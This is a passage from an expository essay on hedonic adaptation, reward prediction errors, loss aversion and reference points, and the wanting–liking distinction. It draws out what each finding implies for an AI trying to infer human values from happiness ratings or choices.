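A missing control group can also make adaptation look more complete than it is. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a study in which newly married people returned to their earlier level of satisfaction within a few years, as others had found. But the satisfaction of similar people who stayed single fell over the same period, so marriage had kept the couples more satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

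How much adaptation researchers find also depends on what they ask about. Luhmann and colleagues found that most events affect people's judgement of their lives more strongly and consistently than they affect day-to-day feelings. In *Dramatic Effects but Fast Adaptation*, Asselmann and Specht (2022) tracked life satisfaction, happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger in 989 people around the death of a partner and 276 around the death of a child. The effects were severe, but people adapted quickly.

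People adapt, but how much depends on the event and the person. Over many years, about a fifth of people show a large and lasting change in life satisfaction.

### When the same number means something else

Someone might rate their life 8 out of 10 before an injury, 4 soon after it and 7 two years later. They may feel almost as good as they used to. Or they may still feel much worse but use the scale differently, so that 10 now stands for the best life possible with the injury. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

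*What Is Perfect Health to an 85-Year-Old?* (Ubel et al., 2005) tested whether the meaning of the top of a scale can change. Older Americans rated their own health from 0 to 100. Some were told that 100 meant "perfect health", others that it meant perfect health for someone their age, and the rest that it meant perfect health for a 20-year-old. The last group gave the lowest ratings. So if a scale doesn't specify the standard, people can change it as they age or fall ill.

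*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis et al., 2005) compared 49 kidney patients on dialysis with 49 healthy people, who used handheld computers to report their mood at unpredictable moments for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's. This suggests that much of the adaptation was real, because saying how you feel right now calls for less comparison with other possible lives than rating your life as a whole. It isn't conclusive, since a patient might also come to call a duller feeling "pleasant".

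The panel studies offer some indirect evidence that rescaling isn't strong enough to hide every loss. If people always reset the scale to fit their circumstances, ratings would also drift back up during unemployment and disability, and they mostly don't. Where rescaling does occur, it makes a lasting effect look smaller than it is, so the Swedish lottery winners may have gained more than their ratings show.

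Another possible check is to ask people whether life has got better or worse since the last survey. If their ratings stay the same but they say life has got worse, they have probably changed how they use the scale. This check relies on memory, though, and a person who has adapted may misremember how good life used to feel.

### Adaptation as a learning rule

The resemblance to prediction errors is clearest in a formula that the economists Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein proposed in 1999. In their model, people compare each experience, X, with an adaptation level, AL, which moves part of the way towards each new experience. Luhmann and Intelisano give the rule as AL_t = aX_(t−1) + (1 − a)AL_(t−1), which we can rearrange as

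AL_t = AL_(t−1) + a(X_(t−1) − AL_(t−1))

This is the rule for updating a learned value when there is no later reward to predict. The adaptation level corresponds to the expectation, a is the learning rate, and the bracketed term is the prediction error.

Frederick and Loewenstein then added a term that a pure prediction-error theory lacks. In their model, how good something feels is c + f(X − AL), where f is an S-shaped curve and c is a constant for how good or bad the thing is in itself. Suppose a new relationship starts 4 units above the adaptation level, a is 0.5, c is 2 and, for simplicity, f(x) = x. The relationship feels like 6 at first, then 4, then 3, and eventually settles at 2, so it still feels good after the person has adapted to it. A constant of −2 would leave chronic pain unpleasant however long someone had lived with it.

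The constant can therefore explain why people adapt fully to some events and only partly to others. But if researchers choose its value after seeing how far people adapted, it can fit almost any degree of adaptation.

Feelings can also fade because f becomes flatter while a person's adaptation level stays the same, so that every difference matters less to them. Someone whose adaptation level has risen would feel worse than before on returning to their old circumstances, whereas someone who had only become less sensitive would not. The two are therefore easy to tell apart only after a change reverses.

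### Happiness from one gamble to the next

To find out whether prediction errors affect how people feel, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people choose between certain sums of money and gambles. Each gamble had two equally likely results. Participants made 150 choices in a brain scanner, and after every two or three they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. This equation predicted the ratings best:

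happiness_t = w₀ + w₁Σγ^(t−j)CR_j + w₂Σγ^(t−j)EV_j + w₃Σγ^(t−j)RPE_j

The sums run over all trials j up to the present one, t. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. If they gambled instead, EV is the gamble's average value and RPE is its result minus that average. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how much each of these matters, and w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ makes older events count for less and is unrelated to discounting future rewards. It averaged 0.61, so an event five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of one that had just happened.

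Suppose the baseline is 50, w₂ is 2 per pound and w₃ is 5 per pound. If someone takes a 50/50 gamble between £0 and £2, the expected value is £1, so winning nothing takes their happiness to 50 + 2 − 5 = 47. If the gamble is instead between £0 and a loss of £2, the expected value is −£1, and the same £0 outcome takes their happiness to 50 − 2 + 5 = 53.

On average, the equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's happiness ratings. Participants' money grew from £20 to about £28.50 over the session, but their average happiness fell from 60 to 54 out of 100, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The result was similar when the screen always showed people their earnings. In another version, the researchers hid the results of about half the gambles, and people were still happier after choosing a gamble with a higher average payoff.

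The researchers then put a shorter game on smartphones. They divided the 18,420 players into 92 groups, and all three weights were positive in every group. The slider always started at the midpoint, which might have held ratings down as players won more points. But among the 2,211 players who gained points and whose average happiness was below the midpoint, happiness still rose only from 42 to 43. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists a preregistered 2021 repeat of the study as successful.

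The equation doesn't imply a hedonic treadmill, although these results are sometimes taken as a small-scale version of one. If someone takes a certain £1 on every trial, every prediction error is zero. Yet the certain-reward term builds up to w₁(1 + γ + γ² + …) = w₁/(1 − γ), or about 2.6 times w₁ when γ is 0.61, so happiness stays above the baseline for as long as the money keeps coming. Repeated gambles with a positive average payoff have the same effect through w₂.

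Participants' happiness did not rise with their total winnings because happiness in the equation depends on recent events, so old winnings stop affecting it. This is adaptation to accumulated winnings rather than to a higher rate of reward. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people might also adapt to lasting changes in the rate of reward if their expectations kept adjusting. They did not test this prediction, since their gambles came from the same mix throughout.

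*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats the baseline, w₀, as a person's happiness set point. But w₀ is estimated from the data, so the equation also doesn't explain why one person's baseline is higher than another's, or why it might fall for years after someone becomes disabled.

Momentary happiness also doesn't simply track how much people get. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) varied the size of rewards independently of their probability, which people had to learn. Participants' happiness depended on whether they won more or less often than they had expected, not on prediction errors about the amount, although the amounts did affect their choices. An AI that inferred what participants wanted from their happiness ratings would have missed that they preferred larger prizes.

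The connection with dopamine is weaker still. In the scanner, activity in the ventral striatum rose with the same quantities that predicted happiness. But when Rutledge and colleagues tested whether the gambles affected happiness through this activity, the result was not significant. They think this may be because people had nothing to learn from their prediction errors in this task. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that a drug that raises dopamine made happiness respond more strongly to prediction errors. An earlier study found that such a drug doesn't improve healthy people's mood overall. Dopamine may therefore affect how strongly people react to good and bad news without determining how happy they usually are.

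### Why discontent can help a learner

If adaptation makes people less happy with what they have, why would it have evolved? Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for an answer in simulations. They gave artificial agents an internal reward with three parts:

internal reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the actual reward, Q is the learned value of the action the agent took, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. The second part makes the agent get used to rewards it expects, and the third makes it compare every reward with ρ. The researchers searched for the weights that led agents to collect the most *actual* reward over a lifetime.

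The agents searched a small grid for food and got a reward of 1 for every step they spent on the food's square. In one version the food stayed in place, and in another it moved every 1,250 steps. The table shows the average total reward for the best agent of each type.

| Internal reward | Food stays put | Food moves |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
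| Comparison only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made agents explore. An ordinary agent that finds an empty square learns that the square is worth 0, the same value it gives to squares it has never visited, so it wanders at random. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 gets a reward of −0.9 from the empty square, so it moves on to a new one.

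Expectation and comparison also made it easier for the agent to leave when the food moved. In a simplified version with four squares, the ordinary agent's learned value for the food's location rose to 100, but the value rose to only about 1 for the agent that also used expectation and comparison. After the food had gone, that agent soon left the empty square, while the ordinary agent stayed for a long time.

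When agents had to choose among ten options of nearly equal value, comparing rewards with a high standard lowered their internal reward without bringing in any more reward. When the options kept changing, the best strategy raised the aspiration level at every step. Agents using it collected more and more reward but had less and less internal reward. If internal reward stands for happiness, as Dubey and colleagues tentatively assume, these agents grew less happy as they became more successful.

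The two extra parts affect an agent's preferences differently. In a task that never ends, comparison, which subtracts a fixed aspiration level from every reward, lowers the value of every long-run plan by the same amount. The best plan therefore stays the best, and comparison changes only how the agent finds it. An agent's feelings can therefore depend on its aspiration level without affecting which plan it prefers.

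Expectation does change preferences, in a way that the model's learning rule makes easy to calculate. Once learning has settled, the rule gives

(1 + w₂)Q = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ + γ × (value of the best next action)

Dividing by 1 + w₂ shows that the agent behaves as if its discount factor were γ/(1 + w₂) instead of γ. With γ = 0.99 and w₂ = 1, that is 0.495. The agent would rather have 4 now than 10 three steps from now, because 10 × 0.495³ is about 1.2. So in this model, getting used to things makes an agent impatient, but it doesn't give the agent a reference point for choosing between outcomes that arrive at the same time.

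### An eye for small differences

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker gave an earlier evolutionary explanation in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), which treats happiness as a measuring instrument for comparing options. They assume that happiness has a maximum and a minimum, which we can call 1 and 0, and that people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

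Suppose a forager can climb one of two trees, which yield 10 and 11 kilograms of fruit on average, each with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. The forager can't detect differences in expected happiness of 0.05 or less. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 kilograms, expected happiness is 0.10 for the first tree and 0.11 for the second, so the forager can't tell which is better. Now suppose happiness is 1 for any amount above 10.5 kilograms and 0 for anything less. The first tree yields more than 10.5 kilograms 31% of the time and the second 69% of the time, so expected happiness is 0.31 and 0.69, and the forager can easily tell that the second tree is better.

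If both trees yield ten kilograms more in a better season, almost any harvest passes the old mark and the forager again can't tell the trees apart. Moving the mark to 20.5 kilograms lets the forager distinguish them. Rayo and Becker prove that a single step like this is the best possible happiness function under their assumptions. As the forager's senses sharpen, the best position for the step approaches the average result of the best available choice. Moving the step gives the forager the same advantage that a neuron gains by rescaling its firing to the rewards on offer.

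The best mark uses whatever information predicts how well someone could do. If conditions tend to persist, last year's result is a good guide, and people get used to their own success. Other people's results also help, because they show whether everyone had a good year. In one version of the model, the mark is

own result last year + (peers' average this year − peers' average last year)

Suppose your income stays at 30 while your neighbours' average jumps from 30 to 40. This year you judge your income against a target of 30 + 10 = 40, so you fall short and feel worse. If their average then stays at 40, next year's target is 30 + 0 = 30, which you reach, so you have got used to having richer neighbours.

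This argument is less relevant than it seems to the claim that human utility is bounded. The model puts a ceiling on happiness by assuming that the body's emotions can only be so extreme. But natural selection in the model favours collecting as much fruit as possible on average, with no ceiling on the amount. The step-shaped feeling leads to that result because every option is equally unpredictable, so the tree with the higher average is always more likely to pass the mark.

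The agreement doesn't hold for other gambles. Suppose the mark is 10.5 kilograms, and the forager must choose between a 60% chance of 12 kilograms and a 50% chance of 1,000 kilograms, getting nothing if the gamble fails. Someone who maximised step-shaped happiness would take the 60% chance of 12 kilograms. Few people would, which suggests that we don't choose only by how likely we are to feel successful.

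Both models show how relative feelings could be useful, but neither used data on people's lives. The Rayo and Becker model also predicts too much adaptation. Once the mark has adjusted, expected happiness is the same in every period, however rich or poor the person has become. The model therefore predicts that people who become disabled will return to their earlier happiness as the mark moves down to what they can now achieve, but most of them recover only a little.

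### Birthday cake and the lottery

People can enjoy things they fully expect, which is a problem for the view that happiness is the same thing as prediction error. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of someone who eats cake every birthday and enjoys it despite knowing exactly what to expect.

He also imagines winning a billion dollars. You hear the news on 1 January, the money arrives on 1 February, and you are too busy to spend any until 1 March, when you buy a Ferrari and have an excellent dinner. Alexander guesses that 1 January would be the best day of your life, that the money's arrival would be nice but not nearly as good, and that the day in March would be "pretty great", even though you had expected both the money and the dinner.

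We can work through this with the temporal-difference formula, ignoring discounting. Suppose the win will bring 1,000 units of enjoyment in total, including 10 on 1 March.

| Date | Enjoyment that day (r) | Prediction error (δ) | Enjoyment still to come (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, the news | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 February, the money | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 March, the car and dinner | 10 | 0 | 990 |

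Alexander's guess requires at least two of the table's columns. If happiness were only the prediction error, you would feel wonderful in January and nothing in March, and if it were only the day's enjoyment, the news in January wouldn't affect your happiness. The table also explains why expecting money seems to reduce the pleasure of getting it more than expecting cake does. Money mostly promises later enjoyment, so receiving it changes little for someone who already counted on it, whereas eating cake is enjoyable in itself.

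Alexander published readers' suggestions for the second ingredient in a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten. One reader proposed that the brain registers pleasure separately, through its natural opioids, and that dopamine mainly makes a surprising pleasure memorable and motivating. Another pointed out that a brain can't compute a prediction error without storing a prediction. On that view, excitement fades as partners learn how good their marriage is, but the stored value remains and may explain their contentment.

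Two readers reacted differently to receiving large sums of money. One was ecstatic when a six-figure payment for a house arrived, although he had expected it for weeks. The other found the arrival of about five million dollars anticlimactic. Alexander calls his own explanation very conjectural, and anecdotes like these can't settle whether it is right. But even if a person's happiness returns to its earlier level, we can infer little from that about their preferences. A widow who feels as happy as she did ten years ago may still want her husband back more than anything.

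### Bursts of a second and griefs of years

A dopamine response to a prediction error usually lasts less than a second. In the gambling experiment, an event's effect on happiness halved after about 1.4 trials, or less than a minute. People take about five to seven years to recover from the death of a spouse. If half of that recovery takes two years, grief fades around a million times more slowly than the effect of a gamble.

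The gap doesn't rule out a common mechanism, because a brief error can leave a lasting change in what someone expects. Alexander describes an account of grief along these lines, in which a bereaved person wakes up expecting to find their partner beside them, and the empty bed is worse than expected. The person consciously knows that their partner has died, but these expectations change slowly.

Adapting to a loss could take years if each occasion has its own expectation. If each encounter halves an expectation, one about breakfast would fall below a tenth of its original strength in four days, and one about Christmas in four years. Long grief could then consist of many brief prediction errors, most of them in the first months and a few returning every year.

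In Burke and colleagues' experiments, mice took about as much total time to learn when rewards were rare as when they were frequent. If human expectations worked like that, a widow would learn much more from one Christmas without her spouse than from one breakfast, and adaptation would depend mainly on how much time had passed.

Mood could also extend the effects of prediction errors from seconds to hours or days. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* proposes that mood reflects the accumulated effect of unexpected outcomes, so a run of pleasant surprises leaves someone in a good mood for a while. But a mood built from surprises should fade once the surprises stop, so it can't easily explain why life satisfaction stays low through years of disability. Someone out of work may keep meeting new disappointments, such as rejections and unpaid bills, but after a long time even those should become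 expected.

Measurements in people also show that the fast signal isn't as simple as these explanations require. Kishida and Sands, in *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, review recordings of dopamine in the striatum taken while people bet on a simulated stock market. When people had bet nearly everything, dopamine rose if the result was better than expected and fell if it was worse. When they had bet less, these responses shrank or reversed, because dopamine also reflected what they would have gained or lost with a larger bet.

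### Evidence that would connect the two

A panel study could test the link between prediction errors and adaptation by recording what people expect as well as how they feel. Suppose two workers lose their jobs on the same day, but one has known for a year that the factory would close. If prediction errors drive the change in well-being, the forewarned worker's satisfaction should fall mostly when the news arrives, and the other's when the job ends. Each should then recover as their expectations adjust. If satisfaction stays low in people who now predict their days accurately, something other than prediction error is keeping it low.

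Researchers could also measure how quickly people revise their expectations in a game like the one Rutledge and colleagues used, then follow them until some marry, divorce or fall ill. If prediction errors explain adaptation, people who learn faster in the game should adapt faster to both good and bad events. If they adapt faster to only one kind, that would suggest another cause, such as resilience.

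Even a correlation in both directions could have another cause, since age or general health might affect both learning and recovery. An experiment that changed the learning itself would be more convincing. If a drug or a training method made people revise their expectations faster in the game, and also made them adjust faster to something lasting, such as a new hearing aid or a move to another city, both would probably depend on the same mechanism.

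## Reference points in choices between gains and losses

Someone used to earning $60,000 may feel worse about a salary of $50,000 than someone used to earning $40,000. The two might still make the same choices, so happiness ratings can't show whether preferences depend on a reference point. Economists and psychologists have tested for this dependence since the 1970s using gambles, purchases and paid work, and their results don't rely on recordings from dopamine neurons.

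### Why people turn down good bets

If z is the gain or loss from the reference point, a common form of prospect theory's value function is

v(z) = z^α for a gain

v(z) = −λ(−z)^α for a loss

When α is less than 1, each additional dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. The coefficient λ measures *loss aversion*. At λ = 2, losing $100 counts twice as much as winning $100. People with λ below 1 are gain-seeking: they give gains more weight than losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25 in 1992.

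In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018) recount how the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would accept 100 such tosses. With loss aversion of λ = 2.25 and linear value (α = 1), a single toss is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5, so he would refuse it. He would lose money overall on 100 tosses only about 0.04% of the time, so he would accept them if he judged only the total. Samuelson proved that expected utility over total wealth can't produce this pattern, provided the colleague would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the 100 tosses could lead to.

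In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that diminishing marginal utility of wealth can't explain why people refuse small bets. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich they were. The next $110 must then be worth no more to them than the last $100, so an extra dollar loses at least an eleventh of its value each time their wealth rises by $210. By the time they are $21,000 richer, a dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Even an unlimited gain is worth no more than $2,310 at the original value of a dollar, which is an absurdly low ceiling. Rabin calculated that such a person would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

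A reference point avoids this result. If people value each bet as gains and losses from their current wealth, refusing a small one implies nothing about what a dollar would be worth to them if they were rich.

### Replications and estimates

Kahneman and Tversky's original evidence came from 20 questions about money, answered by students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. Each question had between 64 and 141 respondents. Some questions tested whether preferences reverse when gains become losses. Someone may prefer a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, yet prefer an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. With α = 0.5, the certain gain has a value of 54.8 and the gamble 50.6. For losses, both values are negative, so the gamble is preferred.

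Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original result held for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, although most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The reversal between gains and losses was the least reliable effect, appearing in 73% of the tests across countries. Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices, but this overstates the support for it, because it allows every choice that expected utility allows. Of all the choices, 47% fitted prospect theory alone.

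These results are stronger evidence for a reference point than for loss aversion. When every option is a loss, λ multiplies all the values equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't answer the critics of loss aversion.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient, λ, from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Two narrower meta-analyses cited in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) found lower values. The one on consumers' choices between brands put λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and the one on financial gambles put it at 1.31.

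Some of the higher estimates may come from how researchers present the bets. In one common method, people see a list of bets with the same gain, such as $100, and losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. Most of the losses are smaller than the gain, so anyone who refuses several bets appears loss-averse. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) calculate in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that people answering at random would have an average λ of about 3.5. People may also pick a bet near the middle of the list, much as participants in the learning experiments judged symbols by their place in a range.

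Zeif and Yechiam repeated an earlier study that used such a list, and only 23% of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. They then used losses both smaller and larger than the gain, in random order, and 51% accepted the same bet. Across five studies of this kind, with 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small amounts. The mean λ was 1.16 when losses averaged $40 and 1.54 for amounts around $100. The bets were hypothetical, and people may take more risks when no real money is at stake.

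Loss aversion therefore depends on the stakes and the method, and 2.25 is probably too high for everyday amounts. But even the critics' figures are a problem for expected utility over wealth. Someone with a λ of 1.54 would still refuse a bet with even chances of losing $100 and winning $110, and if they refused it at every level of wealth, Rabin's argument would apply to them.

The endowment effect is weaker evidence of loss aversion than it once seemed. People often demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which looks like an aversion to losing it. But Collins (2019) points out in *The case against loss aversion* that inertia could produce the same result. Zeif and Yechiam also found the effect in people who showed no loss aversion in small gambles.

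### When the reference point is what you expected

Prospect theory doesn't specify where the reference point lies. Most researchers took it to be the status quo, but Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that it is what the person recently expected. In their model, the utility of an outcome c for someone who expected r is

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

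The first term, m(c), is consumption utility, or what the outcome is worth in itself. The second is gain–loss utility. In its simplest form, μ(z) is ηz for a gain and ηλz for a loss, where η is the weight the person gives to gains and losses in general. The table applies this to a salary of $50,000, with η = 1, λ = 2 and m equal to the salary in thousands of dollars.

| Salary the person expected | Consumption utility | Gain–loss utility | Total |
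|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 50 | +10 | 60 |
| $50,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| $60,000 | 50 | −20 | 30 |
| $40,000 or $60,000, equally likely | 50 | −5 | 45 |

In the last row, the person compares the salary with both possibilities. Half the weight goes to a gain of 10 and half to a loss of 10 that counts double.

Expectations can also change what people buy. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper with the same η and λ, and the price is p dollars. If she expected to buy them, walking away scores p − 200, because she gains the p she expected to spend and the loss of the shoes counts as 200. Buying scores 100 − p, so she buys at any price below $150. If she expected to go home without them, walking away scores 0. Buying scores 200 − 3p, because the shoes count once for their worth and again as a gain, while the payment counts once as a cost and twice more as a loss. She therefore buys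 only below about $67. An AI that saw her pay $140 one day and refuse to pay $70 on another might mistake the change in her expectations for a change in her taste in shoes.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people expect to follow the best of the plans they would actually carry out. If nothing is uncertain, the shopper therefore buys whenever the price is below $100, as she would without gain–loss utility. Reference points matter when people face uncertainty or get a surprise. If she was sure of paying $60 and the price is unexpectedly higher, she will pay up to $120. If she was sure of getting the shoes free, she will pay only up to $100, because any payment now counts as a loss.

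If the price of the shoes is equally likely to be $0 or $50, the shopper will plan to buy them at either price, and her expected utility will be 62.5, compared with 75 without gain–loss utility. Kőszegi and Rabin show that a sufficiently loss-averse shopper facing this uncertainty would be better off unable to buy, but with η = 1 this requires a λ above 7, far higher than the usual estimates.

Using expectations as the reference point explains some facts that using the status quo can't. A shopkeeper who sells a pair of shoes doesn't experience giving them up as a loss, because she planned to sell them. Experienced collectors of sports cards, who presumably expect to trade what they acquire, show a much smaller endowment effect than novices.

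### Experiments that change what people expect

Researchers can test the model directly by changing people's expectations without changing the status quo. The early experiments supported it, but several later ones found little or no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, suspected that the mixed results came from assuming that everyone is loss-averse, and ran two experiments with 1,524 people in total.

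In one experiment, 500 people chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line, and otherwise got a fixed sum however much they worked. In the "high" condition this sum was $20 nine times out of ten and nothing the rest of the time, and in the "low" condition the chances were reversed. Without gain–loss utility, an extra line is worth 10 cents on average in both conditions. But to someone who expects $20, small earnings feel like a loss, which more work would reduce. In the model with λ = 2, an extra line is therefore worth 14 cents in the high condition and 6 cents in the low one. People did about 26% more work in the high condition.

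In the other experiment, 1,024 people received an object, such as a thermos, and chose whether to swap it for another. Some knew there was a 50% chance they would have to swap anyway. Loss-averse people should then be more willing to swap, because trying to keep the object leaves them unsure which one they will end up with. On average, the possibility of a forced swap had no effect, and about 38% chose to swap in either case.

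People's responses differed in ways the average did not show. Campos-Mercade and colleagues had first estimated each person's λ from separate questions, and found that about three quarters were loss-averse and one quarter gain-seeking. In both experiments, the more loss-averse people were, the more strongly they responded to the change in expectations. Gain-seeking people became less willing to swap when a forced swap was likely, which offset the others' response in the average.

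This is good evidence that many people use expectations as reference points. But the model predicts that gain-seeking people would work less in the high condition, and they worked slightly more. λ also doesn't seem to be a stable trait. People's λ in money gambles had a correlation of only 0.09 with their λ in the transcription task, and didn't predict how they responded to expectations. An AI that measured someone's loss aversion with gambles would therefore learn little about how they would react to a disappointing job offer.

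### Does dopamine add anything?

A reward prediction error and the gain–loss term both subtract an expectation from an outcome. Stauffer and colleagues note this parallel in their study of monkeys' utility for juice, and suggest that less juice than the monkey predicted might count as a loss in the economic sense.

The parallel doesn't extend to the relative weight of gains and losses. Because firing can't fall below zero, dopamine neurons have about five times as much room to signal "better than expected" as "worse", whereas loss aversion gives losses more weight. If we read the firing range as a value function, the loss-aversion coefficient λ would be about 0.2, and the person would accept an even chance of winning $25 or losing $100, which hardly anyone would do.

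That isn't evidence against loss aversion, because a signal with a small range can still have a large effect. Other brain areas could amplify a small dip in firing, respond to how long it lasts, or register losses in some other way. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that a kink in the utility curve at the reference point might also explain why the dips didn't track the monkeys' losses, but they left testing this to later experiments. The neural data don't establish loss aversion either, so the evidence for it has to come from people's choices.

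Temporal-difference learning and Kőszegi and Rabin's model also differ in timing. Suppose you have long expected $100 and learn five minutes before it's due that it won't arrive. In temporal-difference learning, the negative error occurs when you get the news, and there is no further error when the money doesn't arrive. Kőszegi and Rabin use expectations from the recent past as the reference point, so in their model the missing money still counts as a loss five minutes later.

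A later version of their model, in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008), is closer to the dopamine signal. In it, people gain or lose utility when their beliefs about present and future consumption change, and bad news weighs more than good. Suppose you learn on Monday that you will receive something worth 10 and on Tuesday that you won't. The two prediction errors cancel out, but with η = 1 and λ = 2, the good news adds 10 and the bad news subtracts 20, so you end up worse off than if you had heard nothing. An AI that used this model would have reason not to raise your hopes and then disappoint you, unlike one that counted only positive prediction errors.

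### A real cost or a mistake

Disappointment is unpleasant, so someone who turns down a gamble to avoid it may be choosing sensibly. If so, an AI should count the disappointment along with the money. But people may also refuse because of how someone described the gamble, or because they expect a loss to hurt more than it will. O'Donoghue and Sprenger raise both possibilities. They argue that gain–loss utility should count towards a person's welfare if it reflects real pleasure and pain, but doubt that it always does, because small changes in an experiment's procedure can change what people treat as a loss.

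One test is to change the description while keeping the outcomes and the person's expectations the same. An employer could describe a $50,000 salary as $5,000 more than last year's or as $5,000 less than the industry average. If an applicant who knows both facts accepts under one description and refuses under the other, at least one choice doesn't reflect a stable preference about salaries.

Researchers can also compare the disappointment people predict with the disappointment they later report. Someone who refuses Samuelson's coin toss gives up $50 on average. If they expect a loss to ruin their week, but people who lose have forgotten it by dinner, they probably refused because they predicted badly. They could then learn how people who lost felt and choose again. If they still refuse, perhaps because avoiding even an hour of regret is worth $50 to them, their choice looks much more like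 a preference.

Another check is to consider the choices as a group. Someone who keeps refusing favourable bets on a coin toss could look at the likely total from a hundred of them, as Samuelson's colleague did. If they would rather have accepted them all, they refused because they looked at each bet too narrowly. If they would still refuse because they would feel every loss along the way, the total leaves out something they care about.

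Even when disappointment makes someone worse off, lowering their expectations doesn't necessarily do them good. In the salary example, an employer who plans to pay $50,000 can raise the worker's total from 50 to 60 by promising only $40,000. The worker may well enjoy the surprise, but might have turned down another job or postponed buying a house because of the false figure. They could reasonably prefer to have known the truth, and the model's total doesn't include that preference.

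## Wanting, liking, choosing and endorsing

A worker who would rather know her true salary than enjoy a pleasant surprise cares about something besides how she feels. To learn her values, an AI could look at what she feels driven to pursue, what she enjoys, what she chooses, or what she would still endorse after thinking it over. These usually agree, but they can conflict. A smoker who has promised himself to quit may want a cigarette and choose to light it, even though he barely enjoys it and doesn't endorse smoking it.

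### Rats that liked sugar but wouldn't eat

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. The researchers judged a rat's pleasure from its face, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Some of the rats had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum and never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. They still showed the normal signs of pleasure when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths.

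Robinson and Berridge call the pull of a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of getting it "liking". They use quotation marks because "wanting" can steer behaviour without any conscious desire. In a study they review, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for saline. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. By contrast, people with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek them out.

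An animal can even "want" something painful. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, put rats in a chamber with a metal rod that shocked them when they touched it. In some of the rats, coming within two centimetres of the rod triggered a laser that stimulated central amygdala neurons with D1 dopamine receptors. These rats took about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than two for control rats, and repeatedly climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. Some of them wouldn't work for the laser alone but were still strongly attracted to the rod. When the researchers switched the laser off, the rats' contacts with the rod fell to less than 15% of the earlier level. An AI that inferred these rats' values from their efforts would have given them more shocks.

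However, the two systems normally work together. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* argues that how pleasant people find something is usually very closely related to how willing they are to act to get it. Dopamine may also matter for some human pleasures. *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* reports an experiment in which levodopa, which raises dopamine, enhanced people's responses to music, while a drug that blocks dopamine dampened them. Levodopa can also change expectations of pleasure. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* (Sharot, Shiner and colleagues, 2009), people who were given levodopa while imagining pleasant future events later expected more pleasure from those events.

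### Decision utility and experienced utility

Kahneman drew a similar distinction for economists. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and *experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, treats decision utility as close to "wanting" and experienced utility as close to "liking". Dayan also adds *predicted utility*, how much someone expects to like an outcome, and *remembered utility*, how much they recall having liked it.

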